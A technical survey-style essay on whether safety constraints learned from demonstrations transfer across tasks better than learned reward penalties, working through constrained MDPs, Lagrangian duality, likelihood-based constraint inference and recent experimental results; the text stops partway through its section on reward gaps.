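# Whether learned constraints transfer across tasks better than learned reward penalties

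## Constraints, penalties and what transfer means

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. This is the introductory example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). People seldom write such rules down because a human helper would already know them, so the robot may have to infer them by watching a person or another agent that obeys them. That person or agent is called the demonstrator, or often the "expert" in papers.

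The robot can store what it infers as a constraint or as a learned penalty. A constraint is a limit separate from the task score, such as "break no plates". A learned penalty is a deduction from that score, such as ten points for each broken plate.

$$\text{Limit: maximise task score, subject to broken plates} \le 0$$

$$\text{Deduction: maximise task score} - 10 \times \text{broken plates}$$

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constraint carries over to new tasks and surroundings in cases where the penalty fails. Within one unchanging kitchen, however, the two can produce exactly the same behaviour.

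### The constrained decision problem

The usual model is a Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state $s$ (such as the positions of the arm and plates) and the agent takes an action $a$ (such as closing the gripper). The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The task reward $r(s,a)$ is the numerical score for doing the task and does not account for any rules.

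Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$; with $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.37 today. The value of a policy is the expected discounted total:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that look for a policy with a high value by trial and error.

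To add a rule, one adds a cost function $c(s,a) \ge 0$, a second score for how much each state and action counts against the rule, and a limit $d$ on its expected total. The constrained problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le d.$$

A constraint is the pair: the cost function together with its limit. With $d = 0$ it is a hard constraint and with $d > 0$ a soft one. (Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the hard case slightly more generally, as a limit equal to the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, but they note that earlier work commonly takes this to be zero.)

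A hard limit requires the expected total cost to be zero. Since costs are never negative, every run that has any chance of happening must be free of violations. A soft limit restricts only the average, so the robot may do something whose cost is far above the limit if it does so rarely enough. Discounting loosens a soft limit further, because a plate that breaks late in the run counts less toward the limit than one that breaks at the start.

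*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, uses a two-state example to show that a constraint on an average can permit different behaviour in the same state, depending on how often the agent starts in the other one. The agent starts on the left with probability $\beta$ and on the right otherwise. Moving from left to right earns a point of task reward but loses a point on a second score, which must average at least zero. Starting on the right earns a point on both. If only the immediate step counts ($\gamma = 0$) and $\beta$ is above one half, the best policy stays on the left with probability $(2\beta - 1)/\beta$. This probability is 0.75 for $\beta = 0.8$, and for $\beta = 1$ the agent must always stay. Hard constraints on non-negative costs do not depend on the starting distribution in this way, which is one reason to treat them separately from average constraints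 when asking what transfers.

### The multiplier that joins the two encodings

The standard way to solve the constrained problem turns the limit into a deduction. One picks a weight $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, and forms the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi, r) - \lambda\big(J(\pi, c) - d\big) = J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) + \lambda d$$

The last term does not depend on the policy, so for any fixed $\lambda$ the agent faces an ordinary unconstrained problem with reward $r - \lambda c$, the task reward minus a penalty. Kim and colleagues search for the right $\lambda$ by starting it at zero and training a policy. They then raise $\lambda$ if the policy's cost exceeds the limit and lower it (though never below zero) if it does not. They repeat this cycle for a set number of rounds.

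For every $\lambda$, the best achievable value of $L$ is at least as high as the best value of the constrained problem, so the smallest of these values over all $\lambda$ is the tightest upper bound the method can give. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that this bound is exact if reward and cost are bounded and at least one policy lies strictly inside the limit (Slater's condition). Because the problem is not convex in the policy, their proof works with the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state and action. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so there is no gap between the bound and the best constrained value. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025)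 uses the theorem in one of its own duality proofs.

The second condition fails for the rules that matter most here. If costs are never negative and the limit is zero, no policy can lie strictly inside the limit, so the theorem does not apply as it stands. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) shows a related problem, in that its bound on the optimal multiplier loosens as the margin by which a policy can stay inside the limit shrinks. Yue and colleagues quote the duality theorem for the constrained problem in general, but their main safety results concern hard constraints.

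Other work fills the gap. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study a rule of the form "never enter the failure set", the states in which the rule has already been broken, under deterministic dynamics. They assume that once failure has become unavoidable it arrives within at most $T$ steps. In discrete time, any penalty on failure above

$$p^\star = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{R_{\text{out}} - R_{\text{in}}}{\gamma} - V_{\min}\right]$$

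then makes every optimal policy of the penalised problem both safe and optimal for the constrained one. Here $R_U$ is the highest one-step reward available once failure is unavoidable, $R_{\text{out}}$ the highest for any action that does not lead to a safe state, $R_{\text{in}}$ the lowest for any action that does, and $V_{\min}$ the lowest value of any safe state under the constraint. The bracket compares what the agent can gain on its way to failure with what it can be sure of by staying safe. The factor in front corrects for discounting, and it can be large: with $\gamma = 0.9$ and twenty steps to failure, it multiplies the required penalty by about eight. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar lemma, in which the sufficient penalty depends on the range of the reward and on discounting.

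For hard rules, then, a large enough penalty can do everything a constraint does. In theory, raising the penalty further does no harm, although Massiani and colleagues note that a very large one can hinder exploration and make the problem difficult to solve numerically. A designer who sets the penalty by hand can leave a generous margin. A penalty inferred from demonstrations has no such margin by default, because the demonstrator's behaviour shows only that the penalty outweighed the gain from breaking the rule in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

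Constraints and penalties agree less closely when the limits are soft. Massiani and colleagues give a small example in which one action is safe and earns nothing, while the other earns a point and leads straight to failure. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and a limit of 0.01 on discounted risk, the best permitted policy takes the risky action a tenth of the time. No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. With a penalty below 10 the agent always takes the risky action, above 10 it never does, and at exactly 10 every policy is equally good. Strong duality still holds, since the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, and the best permitted policy is among those that tie. But an algorithm that returns any one of the tied policies may return one that exceeds the risk limit.

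A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, but the best policy under a soft limit may need to randomise. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found this obstacle in a patrol task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place. Fixed weights on the regions either lead the agent to the wrong mix of places or make all policies equally good. The paper's method keeps changing the multipliers while the agent acts, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. Kim and colleagues instead mix the policies from all training rounds, giving each equal probability.

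So within one fixed environment, the right multiplier usually makes the two encodings agree, exactly for hard rules with a large enough penalty and in optimal value for soft ones. Any difference between them therefore has to come from a change of environment, which can change the right multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, and the formula for $p^\star$ contains the task reward in nearly every term. The cost function and its limit need not depend on either. A robot that carries a constraint into a new kitchen can therefore compute a new $\lambda$ there, and Kim and colleagues scale the learned constraint separately for each task. A robot that carries a learned penalty (Yue and colleagues call it a "reward correction term") has only the product $\lambda c$, with $\lambda$ fixed at the value that suited the old kitchen.

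### Four kinds of change

The robot learns the rule in the source environment and then applies it in the target environment. Liu and colleagues write that constraints learned from data generalise well across multiple environments. That claim covers at least four situations, which have different requirements for a cost function.

The mildest form of transfer changes only the task reward. For example, a robot that made sandwiches now clears the table, with the same arm and plates in the same room. Kim and colleagues study this setting, using tasks that differ in reward but share the same dynamics and constraint. Each state keeps the same constraint cost, and only the incentive to violate the constraint changes.

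Transfer is harder when the dynamics change. If the plates are now wet, the robot's states and actions are the same and a broken plate is as bad as before, but a grip that used to be safe may now end in a fall. A cost function that marks the broken plate still works after this change, but one that marks particular grips may not.

With a new agent body, the available actions may differ. A cost function over the joint torques of one arm is undefined for an arm with different joints, whereas a cost function over the condition of the plates does not depend on the arm and can transfer. A new layout creates the same problem for states, because another kitchen contains situations that the first one did not. A table of costs with one entry per location has no entries for the new locations. A cost function learned from features such as the distance between gripper and plate gives a number for every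 new situation, but that number may be wrong.

The formal results cover only some of these changes. Yue and colleagues assume that source and target share one finite set of states and one finite set of actions, but allow the reward, the dynamics and even the true rule to differ, so their analysis covers the first two kinds of change. It covers a new layout only if the layout can be described as different dynamics over the same locations, as when a wall moves, and a new body only if it has the same actions. Their grid-world experiments raise the chance that a random action replaces the chosen one from 0.05 to 0.1, and at the same time raise the reward at the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, depending on the grid. A gap between the two methods in these experiments is evidence about transfer, but we cannot tell which change caused it.

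### Two standards of success

If successful transfer means only an absence of violations, a robot that never moves has transferred the rule perfectly. Yue and colleagues therefore treat safety and optimality as separate questions. They note that a constraint that blocks everything the demonstrator did not do is a trivial way to be safe, and that it sacrifices the task. Kim and colleagues similarly criticise earlier methods for tending to forbid all untaken behaviour instead of only the unsafe part, and they expect such constraints to generalise poorly once the reward changes.

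The stricter standard is good task performance without violations. To measure it, Yue and colleagues take the policy that is optimal under the true cost function and score it in the target environment using the learned cost function. The score is the Lagrangian plus a small bonus for randomness. The learned cost function counts as transferable, up to a chosen tolerance, if the policy's score is within that tolerance of the best achievable score. A large shortfall means that the learned cost function penalises behaviour that the true rule permits.

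They apply this second standard only to constraints. They reason that safety comes before optimality, so a method that cannot guarantee safety need not be considered further. That priority is defensible, but their theory does not show which encoding does the task better in target environments where the penalty happens to be large enough to keep the robot safe.

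## How a constraint and a penalty are learned from the same demonstrations

Penalty-learning and constraint-learning methods both start from the fact that the demonstrator passed up behaviour that would have earned more task reward.

### The shared clue

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with two bridges. An agent earns more reward the sooner it reaches its goal, and the lower bridge is on the shorter route. In the real world a lion occupies that bridge, so the demonstrator takes the upper one. The training simulator contains no lion, so an agent that learns there from reward alone takes the lower bridge. An observer who knows the task reward can see that the demonstrator passed up a better route and infer that something rules out the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

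This inference requires knowing the task reward, because otherwise the detour could just as well mean that the demonstrator likes the upper bridge. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a whole reward function from demonstrations. *Inverse constraint learning* usually takes the task reward as given and infers only the rule missing from it.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) describes an earlier version of this reasoning by Chou, Berenson and Ozay. Their 2018 method samples trajectories (sequences of states and actions) that earn more reward than the demonstrated ones. The forbidden region must then lie somewhere that the higher-reward trajectories go and the demonstrations do not. Many possible regions usually fit that description, and Scobee and Sastry set out to rank them.

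### Ranking constraints by likelihood

Their ranking needs a model of how a demonstrator chooses, and they take it from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the demonstrator as noisily optimal. If $C$ is the set of forbidden state-action pairs and $R(\tau)$ the total reward of trajectory $\tau$, then

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \begin{cases} e^{R(\tau)}/Z(C) & \text{if } \tau \text{ avoids } C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau \text{ avoids } C} e^{R(\tau)}.$$

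One extra point of reward makes a permitted trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and a forbidden trajectory never occurs. For $N$ independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

$$P(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^N e^{R(\tau_i)},$$

provided that no demonstration enters $C$. If one does, the likelihood is zero.

The rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on $C$, so the likelihood rises only if $Z(C)$ falls. The best constraint therefore rules out as much of the probability of an unconstrained agent's trajectories as possible, without ruling out any trajectory the demonstrator took.

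A three-by-three grid is small enough to work through by hand:

$$\begin{array}{|c|c|c|} \hline \text{top left} & \text{top middle} & \text{top right} \\ \hline \text{start} & \text{centre} & \text{goal} \\ \hline \text{bottom left} & \text{bottom middle} & \text{bottom right} \\ \hline \end{array}$$

Each move goes one cell up, down, left or right and subtracts one point from the agent's reward. The agent can make at most four moves and can't enter a cell twice, which keeps the list of possible routes to seven. The direct route through the centre takes two moves and has weight $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The other six take four moves and have weight $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ each. The weights add up to about 0.245, so an unconstrained agent takes the direct route with probability 0.55 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

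Now suppose the demonstrator goes once along the top row. The start, the goal and the three top cells are on its route, so none of them can be forbidden. The other four cells are candidates:

| Cell to forbid | Routes removed | Probability removed | Probability of the demonstration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Bottom middle | 3 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
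| Bottom right | 2 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The centre is clearly the best candidate for the constraint, because the most attractive route runs through it and the demonstrator did not use it. Forbidding the centre leaves only the top and bottom routes, each with probability one half.

The algorithm could go on to forbid any bottom cell. This would remove the last alternative to the demonstration and raise the demonstration's probability to 1, although the demonstrator may have chosen the top row by chance. Maximum likelihood always favors adding such constraints. Scobee and Sastry note that if every set of state-action pairs is a candidate, the most likely constraint forbids everything the demonstrator did not do.

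They counter this in two ways. First, they add constraints one at a time, each covering a single state, action or feature (a property shared by certain state-action pairs). Second, they stop when the next constraint no longer improves the fit by more than a threshold. They judge fit by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's trajectory probabilities are from the frequencies in the demonstrations. Unlike the likelihood, it does not change when more demonstrations of the same kind are added.

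With one demonstration on the small grid, the divergence is $-\ln$ of that demonstration's probability. It falls from 2.59 to 0.69 when the algorithm forbids the centre, and then to 0 when it forbids a bottom cell. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry use in their main experiments, the algorithm would accept the false constraint on the bottom cell. A second demonstration along the bottom row prevents this mistake, because every bottom cell is then on a demonstrated route and forbidding the centre already makes the fit perfect.

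Adding constraints greedily can miss the best combination, but after $i$ rounds the algorithm has still removed at least a fraction $1 - ((i-1)/i)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ constraints could remove. This lower bound is 75% for two constraints and never falls below about 63%.

Scobee and Sastry's own grid is nine by nine, with diagonal moves, a reward for short paths and two features attached to certain cells. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a second forbidden action, moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move, so the algorithm didn't need a constraint to explain its absence. False constraints became rarer as the number of demonstrations increased. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold,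 the fit could look excellent even though many of the selected constraints were false.

Another experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, mapped to a grid of one-foot cells. The task reward came from walks through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle but left some obstacle cells unmarked, because the marked cells already made people unlikely to enter the others. It also marked three cells wrongly. The result is good enough to predict how people will walk across this floor, but a different start and goal could make some of the unmarked obstacle cells attractive, and the learned constraints would not keep an agent out of them.

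The probability formula is also exact only when the dynamics are deterministic, since otherwise chance affects which trajectories occur. The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. A single demonstration through the centre of the small grid would rule out the centre as a candidate, however many others went around it.

### From a list of cells to a neural network

A robot whose state is a long list of continuous numbers has too many candidate constraints to check one by one. Anwar and colleagues instead use a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is meant to be near 1 for permitted state-action pairs and near 0 for forbidden ones. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step brings it close to zero.

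They put this score in the place of the yes-or-no test in Scobee and Sastry's likelihood and differentiate with respect to the network's parameters $\theta$. Let $g(\tau)$ be the gradient of $\log \zeta_\theta(\tau)$, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a trajectory's score fastest. The parameters then move in the direction

$$\text{average of } g \text{ over the demonstrations} \;-\; \text{average of } g \text{ over the policy } \pi_\theta.$$

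The first term raises the score of what the demonstrator did. The second lowers the score of what the learner does, averaged over trajectories of $\pi_\theta$, the best policy under the current constraint. The terms cancel where the learner and demonstrator behave alike, and the score drops where the learner pursues reward and the demonstrator does not.

On the small grid, suppose the network has one adjustable number per cell and turns it into a score $\zeta$ with a sigmoid function. The update for each cell is $(1-\zeta)$ times the difference between how often the demonstrator and the learner visit it. With the two demonstrations, one along the top and one along the bottom, and a learner that still ignores the constraint, the difference for the centre is $0 - 0.85 = -0.85$, so its score falls quickly. For the top middle cell it is $0.5 - 0.22 = +0.28$, so that score rises. Once the learner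 stops visiting the centre, both frequencies there are zero and the centre's score stops changing.

A flexible network can still overfit a small set of demonstrations, so Anwar and colleagues add a sparsity term to the objective:

$$-\delta \sum_{\tau} |1 - \zeta_\theta(\tau)|, \qquad 0 \le \delta < 1,$$

where the sum covers both the demonstrations and the learner's own trajectories. It lowers the objective whenever a trajectory scores below 1, and so favours constraints that forbid little. It does the same job as the stopping threshold in the older method, and like the threshold it has to be set by hand.

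The method finds the learner's policy by treating $1 - \zeta_\theta$ as a cost and solving a constrained problem with a Lagrange multiplier. The paper is about hard constraints, but the network's output never quite reaches 1, so every trajectory has some cost and a limit of zero would exclude every policy. Anwar and colleagues therefore approximate the hard constraint with a soft one that has a very small positive limit.

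One test of the method used a small track where an agent was meant to drive clockwise laps, collecting three points on certain tiles. An agent that learned from reward alone stepped back and forth on one tile instead. Two other tests used simulated robots, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that could move backwards more easily than forwards. The constraint forbade them from going more than three units behind the origin. In all three environments, the method reached the demonstrator's performance.

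A rival method that stored the rule as a penalty did equally well in the source environment. Anwar and colleagues built it from GAIL, an imitation-learning method that trains a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The rival added $\log \zeta$ to the task reward, so a step whose score $\zeta$ was near zero incurred a very large deduction. The tie would be expected if the right multiplier makes the two encodings equivalent in that environment. The two methods' results differed only when Anwar and colleagues applied what each had learned to other robots.

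### Three nested optimisations

The procedure has three levels. Kim and colleagues wrote them as a single problem, which Yue and colleagues also use. With $\pi_E$ for the demonstrator's policy, it is

$$\max_{c}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - \lambda c) - J(\pi,\, r - \lambda c) \Big].$$

The innermost level trains a policy for a fixed cost function and multiplier. The middle level adjusts the multiplier until the policy stays within the limit, and the outermost level changes the cost function.

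It is not obvious from this expression what limit the policy has to respect. Collecting the terms that contain $\lambda$ makes it visible. For a fixed cost function, the two inner levels equal

$$J(\pi_E, r) - \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \Big[ J(\pi, r) - \lambda \big( J(\pi, c) - J(\pi_E, c) \big) \Big].$$

The part in square brackets is the Lagrangian of a constrained problem whose limit is the demonstrator's expected cost. Where duality holds, the inner levels therefore find the highest task reward that any policy can earn without exceeding that cost. The outer level searches for a cost function that lowers this reward to what the demonstrator earned. The reward cannot go lower, because the demonstrator's own policy always meets the limit. The best value of the whole expression is zero, and a cost function reaches it when every policy that earns more than the demonstrator also has a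 higher expected cost.

This expresses the shared clue mathematically. The objective alone does not rule out excessive constraints, since it also reaches zero with a cost on everything the demonstrator did not do.

The nesting makes training slow and delicate. Each change to the cost function requires a new multiplier, and each new multiplier requires a new policy. Anwar and colleagues save time by updating the network several times per policy. They reweight the old trajectories to correct for the changed constraint and stop updating once the old and new policies differ too much. When they removed the reweighting and the early stopping from the cheetah experiment, they found that both were important to the method's success.

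### Merging the multiplier and the cost

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), remove the middle level. The policy only ever responds to the product $\lambda c$, so they learn that product directly as one function $\tilde c$:

$$\max_{\tilde c}\; \min_{\pi}\; \Big[ J(\pi_E,\, r - \tilde c) - J(\pi,\, r - \tilde c) \Big]$$

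This is a learned penalty. What remains is close to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with a known task reward and an unknown deduction.

Hugessen and colleagues prove that the merged and nested problems have the same best value if the family of candidate cost functions forms a convex cone. Their proof uses the fact that such a family contains every non-negative multiple of each of its members. Any solution of the merged problem is also available in the nested one with $\lambda = 1$, so the nested problem's best value is at least as good. Conversely, if $c$ is a candidate then so is $\lambda c$, which is directly available in the merged problem, so the merged problem's best value is at least as good as the nested one's.

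On the small grid, the best route through the forbidden centre earns two points more than the best route around it. This difference is the reward gap, and a penalty must exceed it to stop an agent that always takes the best route from crossing the centre. A network whose output lies between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, needs a multiplier above 2 to produce such a penalty. A network with unbounded output can learn a penalty of 2.5 without a multiplier.

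A second part of the theorem concerns rewards and costs that are weighted sums of fixed features, with any weights allowed. If the set of policies is also compact (a technical condition), a solution to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also solves the constraint problem. Because the weights can be negative, however, a cost can become a bonus. Hugessen and colleagues recommend keeping costs positive in practice, partly because positive costs are easier to transfer.

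Their simplest version, IRL-Base, keeps the learned cost between 0 and 20 by cutting off values outside that range. They acknowledge that this breaks the condition of their theorem, but expect rescaled rewards to keep the necessary costs within the range. Their fuller version, IRL-Plus, makes three changes:

- It removes the upper limit on the cost and discourages non-zero costs on the demonstrator's own behaviour.
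- It estimates future reward and future cost with separate networks.
- It periodically resets the last layer of some networks, so that early training on the task reward does not leave the policy stuck.

Hugessen and colleagues tested both versions on five simulated robots from a benchmark that Liu, Luo and colleagues released in 2023. Most of the rules restrict the robot's horizontal position. They trained each version for five million steps with five random seeds, then measured the share of episodes with at least one violation and the "feasible reward", which is the reward earned before the first violation. They compared the results mainly with those of the benchmark's implementation of Anwar and colleagues' nested method.

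Hugessen and colleagues summarised the scores across robots with four statistics: the mean, the median, the interquartile mean (which ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores) and the distance from demonstrator-level performance. IRL-Base had significantly fewer violations than the nested method on three of the four, but its advantage in feasible reward was not always significant. IRL-Plus earned significantly more feasible reward on all four and had significantly fewer violations on three. The largest single improvement over IRL-Base came from combining the removal of the upper limit with the new way of discouraging needless costs. This fits the theorem, but they also suspected that cutting off values made the network harder to train.

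The results for individual robots are less clear. On three of the five, at least one of the paper's versions earned clearly more feasible reward than the nested method, with a similar violation rate. On the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped on both measures. The cheetah was also trained on sets of demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the rule. Both IRL-Plus and the nested method kept violations near zero, and IRL-Plus earned more reward on average, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

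The comparison also changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm, not just the number of levels. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with soft actor-critic, which the benchmark's nested method does not use. When they tried the nested method with soft actor-critic, none of the six settings they tested worked consistently. Yue and colleagues write that Hugessen and colleagues demonstrated a better-performing solver. But Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that some implementations of the merged approach are competitive, and say they cannot claim it is always better.

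The paper's experiments did not test transfer, since they measure performance on the same robots and rules that the demonstrations came from. The paper instead argues that the merged cost equals the nested one up to a constant factor, so a designer can use it as a cost function again in a new task and compute a new multiplier there.

For a hard constraint, this works if the learned cost is right, because multiplying a cost by a positive number does not change where it is zero. For a soft constraint, the limit has to be multiplied by the same number, which the merged method does not provide. The claim about a constant factor is also stronger than the theorem, which shows only that the two problems have the same best value. Several quite different cost functions may reach that value, and two algorithms may return different ones.

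Learning the cost and the multiplier together is a separate choice from keeping their product fixed afterwards. Yue and colleagues compare transfer for a learner that does both, adding the old correction unchanged to the new task's reward.

### How much data each needs

Yue and colleagues call the merged approach inverse reward correction and ask how many samples it needs compared with learning a constraint. Since several penalties or cost functions usually explain the same behaviour, they study the whole set instead of a single one.

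To describe these sets, they compare each action with the demonstrator's usual behaviour. Suppose the agent takes an action once and then follows the demonstrator's policy. The advantage of that action is how much more it earns this way than by following the demonstrator from the start. A penalty or cost function explains the demonstrations if it meets these conditions in every state:

| Action | Task reward plus correction, compared with the demonstrator's policy | Expected cost, compared with the demonstrator's policy |
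|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator takes it | Equal | Equal |
| The demonstrator avoids it, and it would earn more task reward | No higher | Higher |
| The demonstrator avoids it, and it would not earn more task reward | No higher | No higher |

The conditions for a penalty are the same for every action that the demonstrator avoids. The conditions for a cost function depend on whether the action would have earned more. They therefore exclude the lazy solution of forbidding everything the demonstrator did not do, but the learner has to work out the sign of each advantage. (The table for costs assumes either a hard constraint or a soft one with a demonstrator that never randomises.)

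The learner in this analysis can pick any state and action and receive a sample of the next state and a sample of what the demonstrator would do in the chosen state. It samples all state-action pairs equally often. This provides much more information than a fixed set of recordings, because the learner can query the demonstrator's behavior in states the demonstrator would never enter.

The error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the true set of explanations and the estimated one, measured from whichever member of either set is furthest from the other. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a largest one-step reward $R_{\max}$, Yue and colleagues show that these numbers of samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors:

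$$n_{\text{penalty}} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{4\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad n_{\text{constraint}} \le \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2 \sigma^2\, S A}{(1-\gamma)^6\, \varepsilon^2}\right)$$

The second bound comes from earlier work by Yue, Li and Liu. Dividing it by the first gives

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4R_{\max}^2} \cdot \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Yue and colleagues emphasise the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. It is about 11 for $\gamma = 0.7$, the discount factor in their worked example, and 10,000 for $\gamma = 0.99$. They attribute the increase to having to estimate the advantages.

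The other factor, $\sigma$, can matter just as much. It grows with the largest possible cost and with the ratio of $R_{\max}$ to the smallest non-zero advantage. If some forbidden action would earn only slightly more than the demonstrator's choice, the learner needs many samples to be sure that it earns more. When this ratio dominates $\sigma$, halving the smallest non-zero advantage roughly quadruples the bound for constraints and leaves the bound for penalties unchanged.

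Both results are upper bounds, so they show how many samples are sufficient but not how many are necessary. A better algorithm or a tighter proof might lower the bound for constraints to match the bound for penalties. Proving a real difference would require a lower bound for constraints that exceeds the upper bound for penalties, and neither theorem provides one. So although Yue and colleagues write that the penalty approach achieves lower sample complexity, they have proved only that its known guarantee is better. The bounds also use $\varepsilon$ differently, as an error in reward in one and an error in cost in the other.

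The experiments are consistent with the bounds. In the source environments of four small grid worlds, the penalty learner's reward and cost settled in fewer iterations than the constraint learner's. This makes it plausible that penalties are easier to learn in such settings, but it does not show that the gap grows with $\gamma$ as the bounds suggest.

### Learning safe behaviour without a separate constraint

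A more recent method learns neither a cost function nor a penalty on particular acts. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, call it SafeQIL. It trains a network $\phi(s)$ to estimate the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The learner's reward is then, in outline, a mixture:

$$\phi(s)\, r(s,a) + \big(1-\phi(s)\big) \log \phi(s)$$

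In a state with $\phi = 0.9$, the learner receives nine tenths of the task reward and loses about 0.01 points, while at $\phi = 0.1$ it receives a tenth of the reward and loses about 2.1 points. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of each unfamiliar state at that of the most similar demonstrated state, which keeps the learner from predicting a large reward in places the demonstrator never visited.

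Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on four simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. A person controlled the robot from a keyboard and produced 40 demonstrations per task, none of which had any safety cost. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode over three random seeds. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it gives the results from whichever of two settings had the lower safety cost. The variational method, which Liu, Luo and colleagues introduced with their benchmark, estimates a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single constraint.

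| Task | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Anwar and colleagues: reward / cost | Variational method: reward / cost | No constraint (soft actor-critic): reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | −0.5 / 43 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 8.2 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | −3.8 / 70 | −15.8 / 146 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
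| Push an object with a car | −0.6 / 57 | 1.2 / 179 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower average cost than Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. The variational method had the lowest cost on the last three tasks, but lost far more reward than SafeQIL on the two car tasks. Some of these averages are very uncertain. For example, SafeQIL's cost on the button task has a standard deviation of 73, slightly more than its average.

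No learning method in the table came close to the human's zero cost, even on the tasks it had trained on. This is a problem for any claim about transfer, because a guarantee that a correct cost function keeps an agent safe on other tasks is of little use if the learner hasn't found a cost function that keeps it safe on its training tasks.

More demonstrations did not generally help either. When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as many on two of the tasks, most methods got worse. They suspect that the person's strategy changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. The likelihood methods assume that one stable rule and one known reward explain all the demonstrations, which may not be true of human recordings.

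SafeQIL doesn't produce a separate constraint that a designer could reuse. Papadopoulos and Vouros state that they do not infer an explicit set of constraints, and the value estimates that guide the policy combine safety with the task reward. The network $\phi$ is separate, so a designer could in principle attach it to another task. But it estimates how much a state resembles the demonstrations, not whether the state breaks a rule. A robot that learned to make sandwiches and then had to clear the table would lose reward for approaching the sink, only because nobody went there while making sandwiches.

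## What happens to each when the task reward changes

Suppose a robot has learned a penalty and a constraint from the same demonstrations, and either one makes it copy the demonstrator perfectly in the source environment. Those demonstrations reveal little about the size of the penalty, and the case for transferring the constraint starts from that fact.

### The argument from the reward gap

Liu and colleagues make the argument with two routes to a goal. The shorter route passes through a forbidden state and earns 10 points, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the longer route. An observer who knows these scores can explain the choice with a constraint that rules out the forbidden state, or with a penalty for entering it. The penalty must be larger than the one-point gap in reward, but it could be 1.5 or 1,000, because the demonstrator would behave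 identically.

Demonstrations give a minimum for the penalty but no maximum. The minimum is the largest extra reward that the demonstrator passed up by following the rule. If breaking the rule would never have earned the demonstrator more than one extra point, its behaviour is no evidence of what it would do for ten.

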